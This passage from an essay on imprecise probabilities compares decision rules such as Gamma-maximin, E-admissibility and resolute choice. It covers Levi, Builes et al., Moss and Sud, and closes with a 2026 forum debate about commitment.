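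The exception is a trader that thinks any relationship between the price and the asset's value is possible. It may abstain at every price, much as in the case of the unknown mix of tickets. An expected utility maximizer could do that too, if it believed that the asset's expected value, given any price, equals that price.

These results concern a single choice of policy. Over several such choices, a Gamma-maximin agent behaves differently from a precise agent, which uses the same prior each time. The Gamma-maximin agent chooses as if its prior for rain were 0.5 when it expects an even mix of tickets, 0.4 when it expects 60% of them to be on rain, and 0.3 when it expects all of them to be. It seems better to say that it uses a prior suited to each set of offers than that it was Bayesian all along.

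Gamma-maximin requires more of the agent than the other two rules do. If the agent has precise probabilities for varied offers, it usually can't keep choosing as it did before, and must choose as some particular precise agent would. But it can do this by following a plan, while keeping its credal set. Adopting the prior gives the same guarantee if the offers are as expected, and a worse one if they change without warning.

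### When averaging over problems protects the agent

The argument against Gamma-maximin's separate picks is closely related to the statistician Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, present Raiffa's reply with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls, each either green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on white, green or yellow. Betting on white wins with probability 0.49, and many people choose it because they know the odds. But someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 0.5, whatever the second urn contains. In the policy argument, the chance of facing one problem or the other replaces the coin toss.

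A defender of Gamma-maximin could question whether the coin removes the uncertainty. In the standard framework, the uncertain event happens first and the coin lands afterwards. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, observe that this order makes no difference to expected utility but excludes some plausible ways of being averse to unknown probabilities, so they reverse it. If the rain agent tosses a coin between its two free tickets and the coin lands first, it will then hold a single ticket with a worst-case value of 0.3, whichever way the coin lands. It could therefore value the toss at 0.3, the average of the two worst cases, instead of at 0.5, the worst case of the two tickets' average. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats whether randomizing removes the uncertainty as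 a matter of the agent's own opinion, and shows how to infer that opinion from the agent's preferences.

The agent also learns which problem it faces before it learns the weather or the color of the ball. If it judges a policy by averaging the worst cases of the separate problems, Gamma-maximin always endorses itself because, as with expected utility maximization, each choice maximizes its own term in the average. But the urn agent must then prefer 1E and 2F to 1F and 2E, even though the first pair is worth 5 and the second 6 whatever the color of the ball. Greinecker and Kuzmics think that models which allow such preferences lack normative appeal. Their view seems right if the agent knows that a fair coin selects the problem and that nobody will touch the urn.

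If the agent doesn't know this, averaging the worst cases can be sensible. Grünwald and Halpern model worst-case decisions as a game against a bookie who picks a member of the credal set, and show that the best decision depends on what the bookie knows when picking. Suppose the bookie can fill the urn after seeing which problem the coin selected. The bookie would then put in no black balls if the agent planned to pick 1F, and 60 if it planned to pick 2E. Picking 1F and 2E would be worth only 2.67, while picking 1E and 2F would still be worth 5. An agent that thinks the seller of a ticket may know something about the weather is in a similar position. Gamma-maximin's separate picks are therefore a reasonable policy against an opponent who moves after the offer, but they are too cautious if chance alone determines the offer.

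Even when averaging protects the agent, the agent must act on the result. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that someone who tosses a coin and gets "green" then faces a plain bet on green. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will want to toss again, and may end up betting on white after all. A limit order solves this problem for a trader because it executes at the set price even if the trader would by then prefer to stay out.

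Kuzmics and colleagues tested how much this matters to people. They gave some participants a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and the experimenter would place the bet it selected. Of these participants, 37% bet on white without further explanation. The share was 23% among those who first watched two short videos, one on Raiffa's argument and the other on the fact that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. Participants without the fourth option could only imagine a coin. Of these, 45% bet on white without the videos and 58% did so after similar videos.

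Each participant made only one choice, because someone who makes several can use one to hedge another. *Randomize at your own Risk* examines this problem in experiments that pay out on a randomly selected choice. The groups had only 54 to 60 people each, and the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. The gap between 23% and 58% is much too large for that, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. This gap suggests that many people who accept Raiffa's argument when someone else will toss the coin do not believe that an imagined toss would commit them to its result.

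## Whether a credal state can be changed by decision

An agent can find it useful to act on a prior that it could not justify believing. Under Gamma-maximin, the rain agent with an even mix of tickets had a reason to buy as if the probability of rain were 0.5, but the mix is not evidence about the weather. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, also gave an account of how an agent may change its credal set and when it has a good reason to.

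### Evidence and commitment

Levi's account, set out in "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (1974) and *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), divides an agent's state of belief into two parts. The corpus, K, contains everything the agent takes for granted as certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, someone who draws marbles from an urn to find out what it holds takes for granted that they can recognize the colors. The confirmational commitment, C, is a rule that assigns a credal set to every corpus the agent might come to have. The agent's present credal set is C(K).

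Suppose the rain agent hears a forecast of rain from a forecaster who predicts rain on 80% of the days when it rains and 20% of the days when it doesn't. The agent adds the forecast to its corpus and updates each member of its credal set by the usual rule for conditional probabilities, which changes that member's probability of rain from p to 0.8p/(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). The range for rain moves from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.63–0.90. The agent's commitment doesn't change, because it already specified what to think after such a forecast.

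Now suppose that the agent adopts a prior of 0.5 without hearing any forecast. Levi (2005) says in *Degrees of Belief* that a credal state cannot coherently change unless the corpus or the commitment does. The agent's corpus hasn't changed, so its commitment must have. This also affects its future opinions, because if it later hears a forecast of rain, it will now have a credence of exactly 0.8.

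Rudolf Carnap thought that an agent should permanently keep the rule it adopts for setting its credences from its evidence. Levi disagreed, arguing that an agent doesn't have to justify its commitment to a rule while it has no reason to doubt it, but should be able to revise the commitment when it does. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, adds that a commitment is something the agent undertakes, whereas Carnap's rules were permanent dispositions. So an agent that bound itself to calculate with 0.5 whatever happened would acquire a new disposition, but it could still regard the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 as permissible.

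### Retreating to a wider set

Levi compares changing a commitment to changing a full belief. Someone who is certain of a claim has to suspend judgment before they can fairly assess a serious challenge to it, since remaining certain would settle the matter in advance. Levi (2002) argues in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that the same is true of probabilities. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in rain, and a colleague with the same evidence has a credence of 0.7 and gives the agent good reason to doubt its own. If the agent switched straight to 0.7, it would be assuming that the colleague was right. To avoid begging the question either way, it needs a credal set that includes both values, which an agent that must always be precise can't have.

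Levi holds that the wider set should also include every value in between, because mixtures of the two opinions have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his reasons for singling out these mixtures as unclear, and notes that a mixture may not preserve an independence that both sides accept. For example, suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.3 on each of two days, the other gives it 0.7, and both treat the days as independent. Their probabilities for rain on both days are then 0.09 and 0.49. An equal mixture gives rain a probability of 0.5 on each day and 0.29 on both days, but independence requires 0.25 for both.

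The agent only has to include in its set the opinions in contention, without retreating to complete ignorance, and it may narrow the set again if it finds a good reason. Levi admits that he has not said precisely what counts as a good reason, and calls this a "larger and very serious issue". His account therefore lacks what an agent would most need in deciding whether to become precise.

### Why convenience isn't enough

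Levi doesn't think precise credences are irrational. He regards a precise credence that logic doesn't require as no less opinionated than a full belief, but sees nothing wrong with being opinionated if one is prepared to reconsider. So an agent that already has a credence of 0.5 may keep it until it has a reason for doubt. But an agent whose credences run from 0.3 to 0.7 would have to justify adopting a precise one. Levi notes that two credal states can each be coherent even though an agent can't justify moving from one to the other.

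Evidence alone may not narrow the set either. Levi describes two urns, C with 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and D with 10 black and 90 white. A ball is drawn from one of them, and the agent has no idea which. The draw counts as a win if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D, so the chance of a win is 0.9 whichever urn it is. The ball is black, which means that the draw is a win only if the urn is C. Under the philosopher Henry Kyburg's rules, the agent should still give a win a probability of 0.9, and so should give C the same probability. Levi objects that this produces a definite opinion from total ignorance. If the agent's prior for C is c, its credence in C after seeing a black ball should be 0.9c/(0.1 + 0.8c). When c can be anything from 0 to 1, this credence can be too, so the set is no narrower than before.

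Levi does say that changing a commitment is often a decision, which the agent makes in light of its goals, but the goal he has in mind is to provide a basis for inquiry, in which the agent uses its probabilities to decide what else to accept as true. The practical arguments for a single prior have little to do with this goal. Elga's bets favored no particular prior between 0.4 and 0.6, and the prior that suits Gamma-maximin changes with the mix of tickets. The agent can also get the practical benefit by following a plan, without changing its opinion about rain.

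Becoming precise can lead an agent into error later, even if the change itself carries no risk of error. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, holds that discarding functions from a credal set carries no such risk, because the functions are neither true nor false. But suppose the agent takes rain for granted once every function in its set gives rain a probability above 0.9, and it hears two independent forecasts of rain, each as reliable as the one above. (Levi's own rule for accepting hypotheses is more complicated than a threshold.) If it starts from a precise credence of 0.5, its credence rises to 0.94 and it stops inquiring. If it had kept its range, its lowest credence would be 0.87 and it would still be in doubt. If it chose 0.5 to make trading easier, that convenience would be part of why it concluded that it will rain.

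### Whether there is a number to find

Narrowing a credal set would be easier to justify if it were a way of finding something out. It can be that only in the case Levi calls "imprecise", where the agent is committed to a number but can't identify it. A statistician might then help by asking questions that reveal the number.

Levi argues against treating the functions in the set as possible truths, using a character invented by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Miss Julie knows that one of two tennis players is much better, but not which. Suppose she thinks the true probability of player 1 winning is either 0.9 or 0.1. If one of these is true, she can assign a probability x to its being 0.9, which makes her overall probability that player 1 will win 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). If x is one half, this comes to 0.5, which is neither of the values she started with but is the only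 number she needs to calculate expected utilities. If x is 0 or 1, she is no longer in doubt. She could decline to settle on a value for x, but if the possible values of x are themselves truths to be discovered, the same problem arises.

Levi thinks the confusion comes from mixing up credences with objective chances. Player 1 may have an objective chance of winning that Miss Julie doesn't know. She can still have a precise credence that player 1 will win, for instance if she knows that a fair coin determined which player was better. A credal set represents a different kind of doubt, about which probabilities to use in evaluating options.

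### Settling the choice and leaving the set alone

The agent can still choose among E-admissible options without changing its credal set by using a secondary criterion that Levi allows, such as picking the option with the best security level. Levi says this criterion doesn't turn an indeterminate opinion into a precise, pessimistic one. The agent has already used everything it believes about the probabilities to find the E-admissible options, and the secondary criterion reflects its other values.

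Levi leaves the agent free to decide what "security" means. Suppose Miss Julie's credence in player 1 winning runs from 3/8 to 5/8, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if that player wins, at a price P within this range. She might compare the worst outcomes, which are −P for buying and 0 for refusing, and refuse. She might instead use the lowest expected payoff across the chances she considers possible. If she knew that the chance of a win was between 0.1 and 0.9, buying would have a security level of 0.1 − P, which is still negative. She could also treat "one of the players wins" as a single outcome of buying. The security level of buying would then be as indeterminate as her credence, and she could not use it to choose between the two options. Levi thinks none of these methods is uniquely rational.

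A secondary criterion coordinates an agent's choices in some cases but not others. If the rain agent refuses every ticket whose price lies within its range, it buys only below 0.3. This policy is E-admissible when all the tickets are on rain, and an observer might conclude that the agent has a credence of 0.3. But the agent would also refuse a ticket against rain at 0.5, which an agent with that credence would buy. With an even mix of tickets on and against rain, it follows the same overcautious policy as an agent that applies Gamma-maximin case by case.

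Walley raises a similar worry about an agent that refuses two bets and misses a gain it could have had by taking both. Levi answers that if the agent expects both decisions, it should consider them together, and if it is unsure whether the other decision will come, it can include that uncertainty in its calculations. This seems right as advice about planning, but it gives the agent no reason to carry out the plan. The rain agent would first find the E-admissible policies and then choose the one with the highest minimum expected utility, which is to buy either ticket at any price below 0.5. But when it is offered a ticket on rain at 0.4 and applies the same two tests to that offer alone, it will refuse.

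### Predicting one's own choices

If an agent leaves its later choices open, it may want to predict them. Levi argued, in papers including some from *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent cannot coherently assign probabilities to choosing each of its options while it is deciding among them.

Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose an option its rule permits. If it assigns probabilities to its options, it must give zero to those the rule forbids. Levi holds that an option the agent is certain not to take isn't available to it. The rule then permits every available option. Levi also argued from betting. A person's credence in an event is supposed to show in the odds they will accept on it. But if someone offers the rain agent a bet that it will buy a certain ticket, the agent can buy the ticket and collect. Whether it accepts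 the bet depends on how much it would gain overall, so its decision is little evidence of how likely it had thought it was to buy the ticket.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined arguments of this kind in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. It seems doubtful that an option is unavailable just because the agent is certain not to take it, since people are often certain that they won't do something they could easily do.

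Even if Levi is right that an agent can't predict a choice it is currently making, the agent still has a reason to coordinate. Pettigrew and colleagues showed that an agent with precise probabilities for its own future picks does no better than one that picks at random. Levi's thesis doesn't block this result, because it allows the agent to have probabilities for choices it will make later. Suppose the rain agent can either fix a price threshold tonight or leave the decision until tomorrow. On his view, it can't predict which threshold it will fix tonight, but it can predict what it will do tomorrow if it waits, and the value of waiting depends on that. If it expects to buy half the time at disputed prices, whatever the price, waiting is no better than tossing a coin.

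A better defense is that the agent may have no basis for such a precise prediction. It knows that it will choose an E-admissible option, but perhaps not which one. Its credal set might then include a function that assigns probability 0.5 to rain and probability 1 to the agent buying only at prices below 0.5. Under that function, leaving the decision open is as good as any policy, so E-admissibility permits it. This defense requires the agent to know very little about its own habits, because an agent that always uses the same secondary criterion can work out exactly what it will do.

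### Moving between precise and imprecise credences

Levi's demand for reasons assumes that something is wrong with changing a credal state arbitrarily. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, ask whether a concern for accuracy can explain what. They say that an agent dilates if it moves from a precise credence to a set containing it without new evidence, and contracts if it moves from a set to one of its members without new evidence. (Statisticians use "dilation" for something else, a widening of the set that comes from learning.)

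On the usual measures of accuracy, such as the Brier score, a precise agent expects its own credences to be more accurate than any other precise ones, which gives it a reason to keep them. Credal sets are harder to score. If each set gets a single number, then, given some plausible constraints, every precise credence has an imprecise counterpart that is equally accurate whatever the truth is, and vice versa. One could instead score each member of a set separately, and count one set as less accurate than another only if every member of the first is less accurate than every member of the second. A set is then never more or less accurate than a credence it contains.

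In their example, Delia's evidence supports her credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but she would enjoy believing in it. She can't justify jumping straight to 0.9, but on the many-scores approach, she has no accuracy-based reason not to widen her credence to the full range from 0 to 1 and then narrow it to 0.9. The same approach can't explain why someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads instead of a range from 0 to 1.

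Builes and colleagues respond by measuring accuracy through guesses. An agent must choose between two claims, and wants to pick a true one. Its credal state licenses a guess unless it is more confident of another available guess, which for a credal set means that every member gives the other guess a higher probability. The argument then goes:

1. If a credence p belongs to a set M, then M licenses every guess that p licenses, because M forbids a guess only if all its members, including p, prefer the same alternative.
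2. M also licenses some guesses that p forbids. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, an agent has to guess that a fair coin will land heads rather than that it will rain. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, it may guess either.
3. So an agent with credence p sees dilating to M as a change that can only add worse guesses, and it should not dilate.
4. An agent with M can't think itself more likely to answer any question correctly by keeping M, because p is one of its own members and p disagrees. So it may contract.

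They compare the two states to a fussy person and an easygoing friend. The friend is happy to let the fussy person choose what they do for the evening, but the fussy person has reason to object to letting the friend choose.

This is almost the opposite of Levi's view, which sometimes requires an agent to widen its set and doesn't let it narrow the set without a reason. Levi has a good reply to the argument against widening, which uses the agent's present credence of 0.4 to evaluate the wider set. If the agent has good reason to doubt that credence, using it this way begs the question. Levi's requirement of a reason would also rule out Delia's transition, because enjoying a belief is no reason to adopt it. Builes and colleagues say one could add a rule against transitions like hers but doubt that anyone could motivate it well. Levi's comparison with full belief is at least an attempt to do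 so.

The disagreement about narrowing depends on what a credal set represents. For Builes and colleagues, an imprecise agent simply lacks some comparative judgments, and lacking a judgment doesn't rule out acquiring it. Levi thinks an agent may be imprecise because it has judged that its evidence doesn't warrant a definite number. Such an agent has a reason not to adopt a credence of 0.5. Builes and colleagues consider this kind of evidential commitment, but don't see how it could rule out 0.5 on grounds of accuracy. They may be right, but an agent can think a credence unwarranted without expecting it to be inaccurate.

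They also point out that contraction might help answer skepticism. A newborn reasoner with an imprecise credence that perception is reliable could adopt a high credence without evidence and learn from there. It could just as rationally adopt a low one, though, so the advantage is mixed.

An agent can also have a practical reason not to contract. Suppose one of restaurants A and B is worth 10 and the other 0, while C is worth 5.5 for certain. An agent whose credence that A is the good one runs from 0.4 to 0.6 chooses C under Gamma-maximin, because A and B each have a lowest expected value of 4. If it contracted to 0.6, it would choose A, which its present rule ranks below C. Under E-admissibility, contracting never makes an option permissible that wasn't already. Builes and colleagues accept that someone with a rule like Gamma-maximin could resist contraction in this way, but they reject such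 rules on other grounds.

Builes and colleagues also looked for accuracy-based reasons against contraction. If agents could abstain from guessing, imprecise agents might have something to lose by contracting, but precise agents would then have no accuracy-based reason to keep their own credences. For example, someone who thinks snow in New York very unlikely in both July and September would abstain from guessing about either, and so would have no such reason to keep a higher credence for September. Jason Konek has proposed accuracy measures that forbid both dilating and contracting, for agents who care more about having accurate credence functions in their set than about keeping inaccurate ones out. Builes and colleagues object that the versions that favor imprecision never allow precise credences.

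Their framework assesses each question separately, and they say it doesn't evaluate collections of guesses. If it did, it would give some agents a reason to become more decisive. Suppose the rain agent must guess either that it will rain or that a coin will land heads, and it knows the coin's bias, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent guesses "rain" when the bias is below q and "heads" otherwise, it is right with probability pq + (1 − q²)/2, which is one half more than the value of a ticket threshold of q. As with the tickets, a cutoff of 0.5 does better than a policy of picking at random when the bias is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can adopt the cutoff without giving up its credal set.

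### Identifying with one credence function

Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) that an imprecise agent can identify with one function in its credal set and act on it without narrowing the set. Identifying with a function is more than calculating with it. Moss compares the agent to someone in a moral dilemma, who may side with one of two duties and act on it while the other still applies. The agent may later change its mind and identify with another function without having learned anything new.

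Lennertz (2022) asks how a function differs from a precise credence if a rule requires the agent always to act on that same function in its set. Moss's agent differs from a precise agent because it is free to identify with a different function tomorrow. A precise agent that changed its credence in this way would be abandoning an opinion without evidence. Levi's agent has even more freedom, since choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit it to any function.

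In Elga's two-bet case, an agent that identifies with a credence of 0.7 in H refuses bet A and, if it doesn't change its mind, takes bet B. If it comes to identify with 0.3 before B is offered, it refuses B too. Moss thinks refusing both can be rational if the agent has really changed its mind, but is irrational otherwise. This fits how people often judge someone who reconsiders a difficult decision. But an agent that expects to waver can see in advance that it may miss the $5 that taking both bets would guarantee. Identifying with 0.7 now doesn't prevent this, because Moss's view lets the agent identify with a different credence before the second offer.

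## Keeping the credal set and committing to a plan

An agent that wants to keep its credal set and still gain from coordinating its choices needs a firmer commitment than identifying with one credence at a time. It could install a prior, get something outside itself to enforce a plan, or be resolute, which means carrying out a plan because it adopted that plan.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

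Suppose again that a fair coin will determine whether the rain agent is offered a ticket on rain or a ticket against rain tomorrow, each at 0.4. The agent can now also take a sure 0.05 tonight and leave before the coin lands. Its credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.7, and it follows Gamma-maximin. Staying and buying whichever ticket is offered has an expected value of 0.1, whatever the chance of rain. But once a particular ticket is on offer, buying it has a lowest expected value of −0.1, so the rule requires the agent to refuse.

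A naive agent picks the best plan tonight without considering whether it will follow through. It turns down the 0.05, then refuses the ticket tomorrow. A sophisticated agent predicts that if it turned down the 0.05, it would refuse the ticket and get nothing, so it takes the 0.05. A resolute agent turns down the 0.05 and buys the ticket as planned.

| Way of choosing | Tonight | Tomorrow | Expected utility |
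|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | stays | refuses | 0 |
| Sophisticated | takes 0.05 | no offer | 0.05 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device for 0.02 | pays and stays | buys | 0.08 |
| Resolute | stays | buys | 0.1 |

The sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.05 for a device that forces it to buy, such as a standing order it can't cancel, but the resolute agent has no use for such a device.

Economists had distinguished naive from sophisticated choice by the 1970s, mostly for people whose tastes change over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Peter Hammond had argued in 1988 for two conditions on choice in decision trees. An agent should treat the later part of a tree exactly as it would if that part were the whole problem, and its choices should depend only on the available consequences, not on the tree's shape. An agent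 that meets both conditions in every possible tree acts on a single ranking that respects Independence, as a precise agent does. The resolute agent violates the first condition, because it would refuse a ticket at 0.4 if it had made no earlier plan. The sophisticated agent violates the second, because it gets 0.05 from this tree but would choose the plan worth 0.1 if it could pick among the same plans in one step.

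Under E-admissibility, the sophisticated agent has more trouble predicting its own choices, because its rule permits it to buy or refuse either ticket. If it expects a 50% chance of buying whichever ticket it is offered, staying is worth 0.05, the same as leaving, and a binding device is again worth up to 0.05. If it has no idea what it will do, it can't use foresight to decide whether to stay. A resolute agent doesn't need a separate forecast, because it will carry out its plan.

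### Installing a prior, binding oneself or being resolute

The three remedies have the same result for the two offers the agent expects. An agent with a prior of 0.5, an agent with a standing order and a resolute agent all buy whichever ticket they are offered.

But a prior also settles choices that the plan doesn't cover. If the seller unexpectedly offers a choice between a free ticket on rain and a sure 0.45, the agent with the prior takes the ticket, which it values at 0.5. The other two fall back on Gamma-maximin and take the 0.45, because the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.3.

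The plan can also rest on a mistake. Suppose the agent learns that the seller never tossed a coin, but looked at a forecast and chose which ticket to offer. The agent then loses its reason for buying whichever ticket is offered, but a standing order to buy will still be carried out. The resolute agent can reconsider, because it resolved to follow a plan made for a coin toss, and being resolute doesn't require ignoring a surprise. The agent with the prior can reconsider too, but it starts from a credence of 0.5.

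New evidence also separates the agents. After the last section's forecast of rain, the imprecise agents' credences run from about 0.63 to 0.90, and the precise agent's is 0.8. If the coin then produces a ticket against rain at 0.4, buying it is a bad idea under every member of the credal set, and only the agent with the standing order buys it. But if someone offers a ticket on rain at 0.75, the precise agent must buy it, whereas the imprecise agents' evidence still doesn't settle whether to buy.

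Binding also costs something, and the device has to hold when the agent tries to escape. An agent that follows Gamma-maximin might pay 0.02 tonight to bind itself and then, once it is offered the ticket, be willing to pay up to 0.1 to be released. An agent that can be resolute pays nothing to keep to its plan. Sud mentions a doubt about whether an intention can move an agent in this way. The doubt goes back to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money for intending to drink it, whether or not you do. Since you know that you will have no reason to drink it once the money is yours, it's hard to see how you could form the intention.

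### Acting against one's present evaluation

Pettigrew describes resolute choice as using one's decision theory to choose a strategy and then sticking with it, even when one would later prefer not to. Most objections concern sticking with the strategy despite that later preference. Elga sees no more reason to keep a plan for its own sake than to avoid breaking mirrors. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, holds that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, and rejects arguments that infer what it is rational to believe or prefer from how rational agents will behave over time. On a view like this, an agent should treat an earlier plan like any other fact about the past. Pettigrew also thinks that self-undermining rules create a dilemma, because an agent facing a choice could follow either the rule or the policy the rule would have endorsed.

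Under Gamma-maximin the dilemma is real, because the plan includes buying the ticket on rain but the rule forbids buying it when applied to that offer. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina defended agents that violate Independence with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can reasonably refuse, because Benjamin has already had his chance. Machina argues that risks an agent has already borne can still matter to what it should do next.

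The rain agent could likewise keep counting the offer it might have had. Suppose it would have bought the ticket against rain. Buying the ticket on rain then completes a plan worth 0.1. Refusing completes a plan worth (0.6 − p)/2, which could be as low as −0.05, so under Gamma-maximin it should buy. This makes the agent's choices consistent, but its reason seems weaker than the mother's. She cares about fairness, and Benjamin really did have a chance, whereas the agent cares only about its winnings, and the ticket that would have balanced the risk of a dry day is no longer on offer. The agent can still say that nothing has surprised it, because it considered exactly this situation last night, with the same credal set, and accepted it as part of the plan.

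E-admissibility and maximality are more permissive about the planned act. Suppose the agent has chosen an E-admissible policy and the offer tells it nothing about the weather. As an earlier section explained, the policy's pick then maximizes expected utility under a single member of the credal set in every problem to which that member gives some chance. E-admissibility therefore still permits the pick when one of those problems arises.

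Maximality also permits the planned option. If an alternative beat it under every member of the credal set, and every member gave the problem some chance of arising, then switching to the alternative would improve the whole policy under every member, so maximality would already have forbidden the policy.

So under these two rules, a resolute agent doesn't have to do anything its rule forbids, as long as its opinion about the world hasn't changed since it made the plan. It only gives up other options that the rule permits. This makes Elga's comparison with mirrors much weaker. The agent has to pick among permitted options somehow, and following a plan that was better beforehand is more sensible than following a whim.

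But the plan needs to be more than a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker would give way to any payment. Suppose someone offers the agent 0.01 to refuse whichever ticket comes. If the agent accepts the offer, it ends up with 0.01 when its plan was worth 0.1. A resolute agent has to turn the payment down, but nothing in its present evaluation requires that. Even with the payment on offer, E-admissibility and maximality permit both taking the ticket and refusing it.

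### Building coordination into the rule

An agent would not need to be resolute if its decision rule did the coordinating. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, follows Moss in looking for the answer to Elga in the philosophy of mind instead of in a new rule. Sud's addition to E-admissibility, which makes Elga's agent take bet A, is such a rule. Sud calls it Forward Looking and designed it for agents that know they face a fixed series of choices between two bets. It permits an action if two conditions hold:

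- The action begins some admissible sequence of present and future choices (one that is best under some member of the credal set).
- The action is not "sequence-dominated". An action is sequence-dominated if the agent might follow it with permitted choices that produce an inadmissible sequence, when some other action would lead to an admissible sequence whatever permitted choices came after it.

The second condition resembles the principle in game theory that players should avoid a strategy if another does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. Here the other player is the agent's later self. Sud thinks it reasonable for the rule to be only forward-looking, since people plan only for the future, which they can affect.

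Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-way bets on a single proposition. Each choice has a pivot, the probability at which its two bets are equally good. Let θ be the pivot of the last choice whose pivot lies within the agent's range of credences. Both bets in that choice are optimal at θ, and every credence in the set favors the same bet in each later choice. At any earlier choice where the credences favor different bets, the bet that is best at θ leads to an admissible sequence whatever happens later, while the other bet might not. Repeating this reasoning back to the first choice shows that every permitted action maximizes expected utility for a precise agent with credence θ.

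The proof shows that, oddly, the rule makes the agent's choices depend on the order of the bets. In Elga's case the pivots are 0.6 for bet A and 0.4 for bet B. If B comes last, the agent must choose as if its credence were 0.4, so it must take A and may take or refuse B. If A comes last, it must choose as if its credence were 0.6, so it must take B and may take or refuse A. Sud acknowledges this and doesn't find it objectionable. But it means the agent acts on a prior set by the order in which the seller offers the bets, and the evidence supports that prior no better than one the agent picks for itself. Sud also notes that the rule may be too harsh on an agent that is certain it will take B, because such an agent doesn't need to take A to avoid refusing both.

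The rule's guarantee no longer holds when each choice has three options. In Sud's example, a contestant chooses one of Doors 1, 2 and 3, and then one of Doors 4, 5 and 6. The prizes depend on a proposition q, and the contestant's imprecise credence in q runs from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the total winnings in dollars, first if q is true and then if q is false.

| First choice | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
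|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

Every first choice could lead to a sequence that wins less than another available sequence, whether q is true or false. Door 1 followed by Door 5 and Door 3 followed by Door 5 both win less than Door 2 followed by Door 6, and Door 2 followed by Door 4 wins less than Door 1 followed by Door 6. Yet at the second choice each door is best according to some member of the set, so no first choice guarantees an admissible sequence. Sud credits Bradley with another example, in which an agent has to add a small prize to one of two incomparable bets and then choose between them. Whichever bet it improves, it may then pick the other.

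A resolute agent can handle both cases. It can plan to open Doors 3 and 6, or decide which bet it will take and add the prize to that one. The rain tree is also a problem for Sud's rule if one extends it to plans that depend on a coin toss. No admissible plan includes leaving with the 0.05, because buying whichever ticket comes is better under every member of the set. The rule therefore requires the agent to stay but then permits it to refuse the ticket. An agent that usually refuses would do better to leave. Sud does not endorse Forward Looking as a complete theory, and stays neutral even on whether rational agents must avoid sequence-dominated actions.

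### The 2026 debate about commitment

In July 2026 Vasco Grilo posted a link to Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and agreed with its conclusion. Grilo was interested in the paper because of Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that, from an impartial point of view, altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another. Grilo thought this argument relied on imprecise probabilities.

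In the comments, Michael St Jules replied that precise agents sometimes need commitments too. One of his examples was Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is extremely good at reading faces, and will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. A selfish hitchhiker would gain nothing by paying once in town. Unless the hitchhiker can commit to paying, the driver foresees that he won't pay and drives away. St Jules argued that if the hitchhiker may use a commitment, it is unfair to deny one to the agent in Elga's case.

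Grilo accepted that the hitchhiker should do as much as possible to commit, but didn't see why this was a problem for precise probabilities. Grilo later said that a driver who insisted on certainty would leave behind a hitchhiker who was not certain to pay, and that this was a problem for the hitchhiker, not for Hammond's principles. St Jules answered that a way of choosing meant to get the best results should not leave you in the desert.

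The hitchhiker case shows that needing a commitment isn't by itself a sign of bad credences. But it differs from Elga's case because the hitchhiker's policy affects whether the driver offers a ride, whereas nobody is predicting what the agent will do about bets A and B. When a precise agent's policy doesn't affect which decisions it faces, it ordinarily has no need to commit, because making the best choice each time already amounts to following the best policy.

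St Jules's other example fits better because it involves no predictor. The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected payoff is infinite. Suppose a precise agent who values payoffs without limit holds a ticket. Whatever the ticket pays will be finite, so the agent would then pay a fee to exchange the winnings for a new ticket. Planning to do this every time is clearly worse than planning to keep the first payout, so this agent also needs to commit to a plan. The example depends on allowing probability distributions with infinite expected values, which Grilo rejects, arguing that ones with finite expected values could explain all the same evidence.

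St Jules also argued that Elga's agent can manage without a commitment. Taking bet A ensures that it won't refuse both bets, which it might do if it refuses A and can't guarantee that it will take B. He proposed ignoring the cases where the two options are incomparable and deciding by the cases where taking A is better, which is close to Sud's second condition. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities were supposed to let the agent refuse A. St Jules replied that they do when A is the only bet, but needn't in every sequence of bets. He conceded that his proposal violates Hammond's requirement that only the available consequences matter, since it rules out refusing A and then taking B, a plan the agent could have chosen in a single step.

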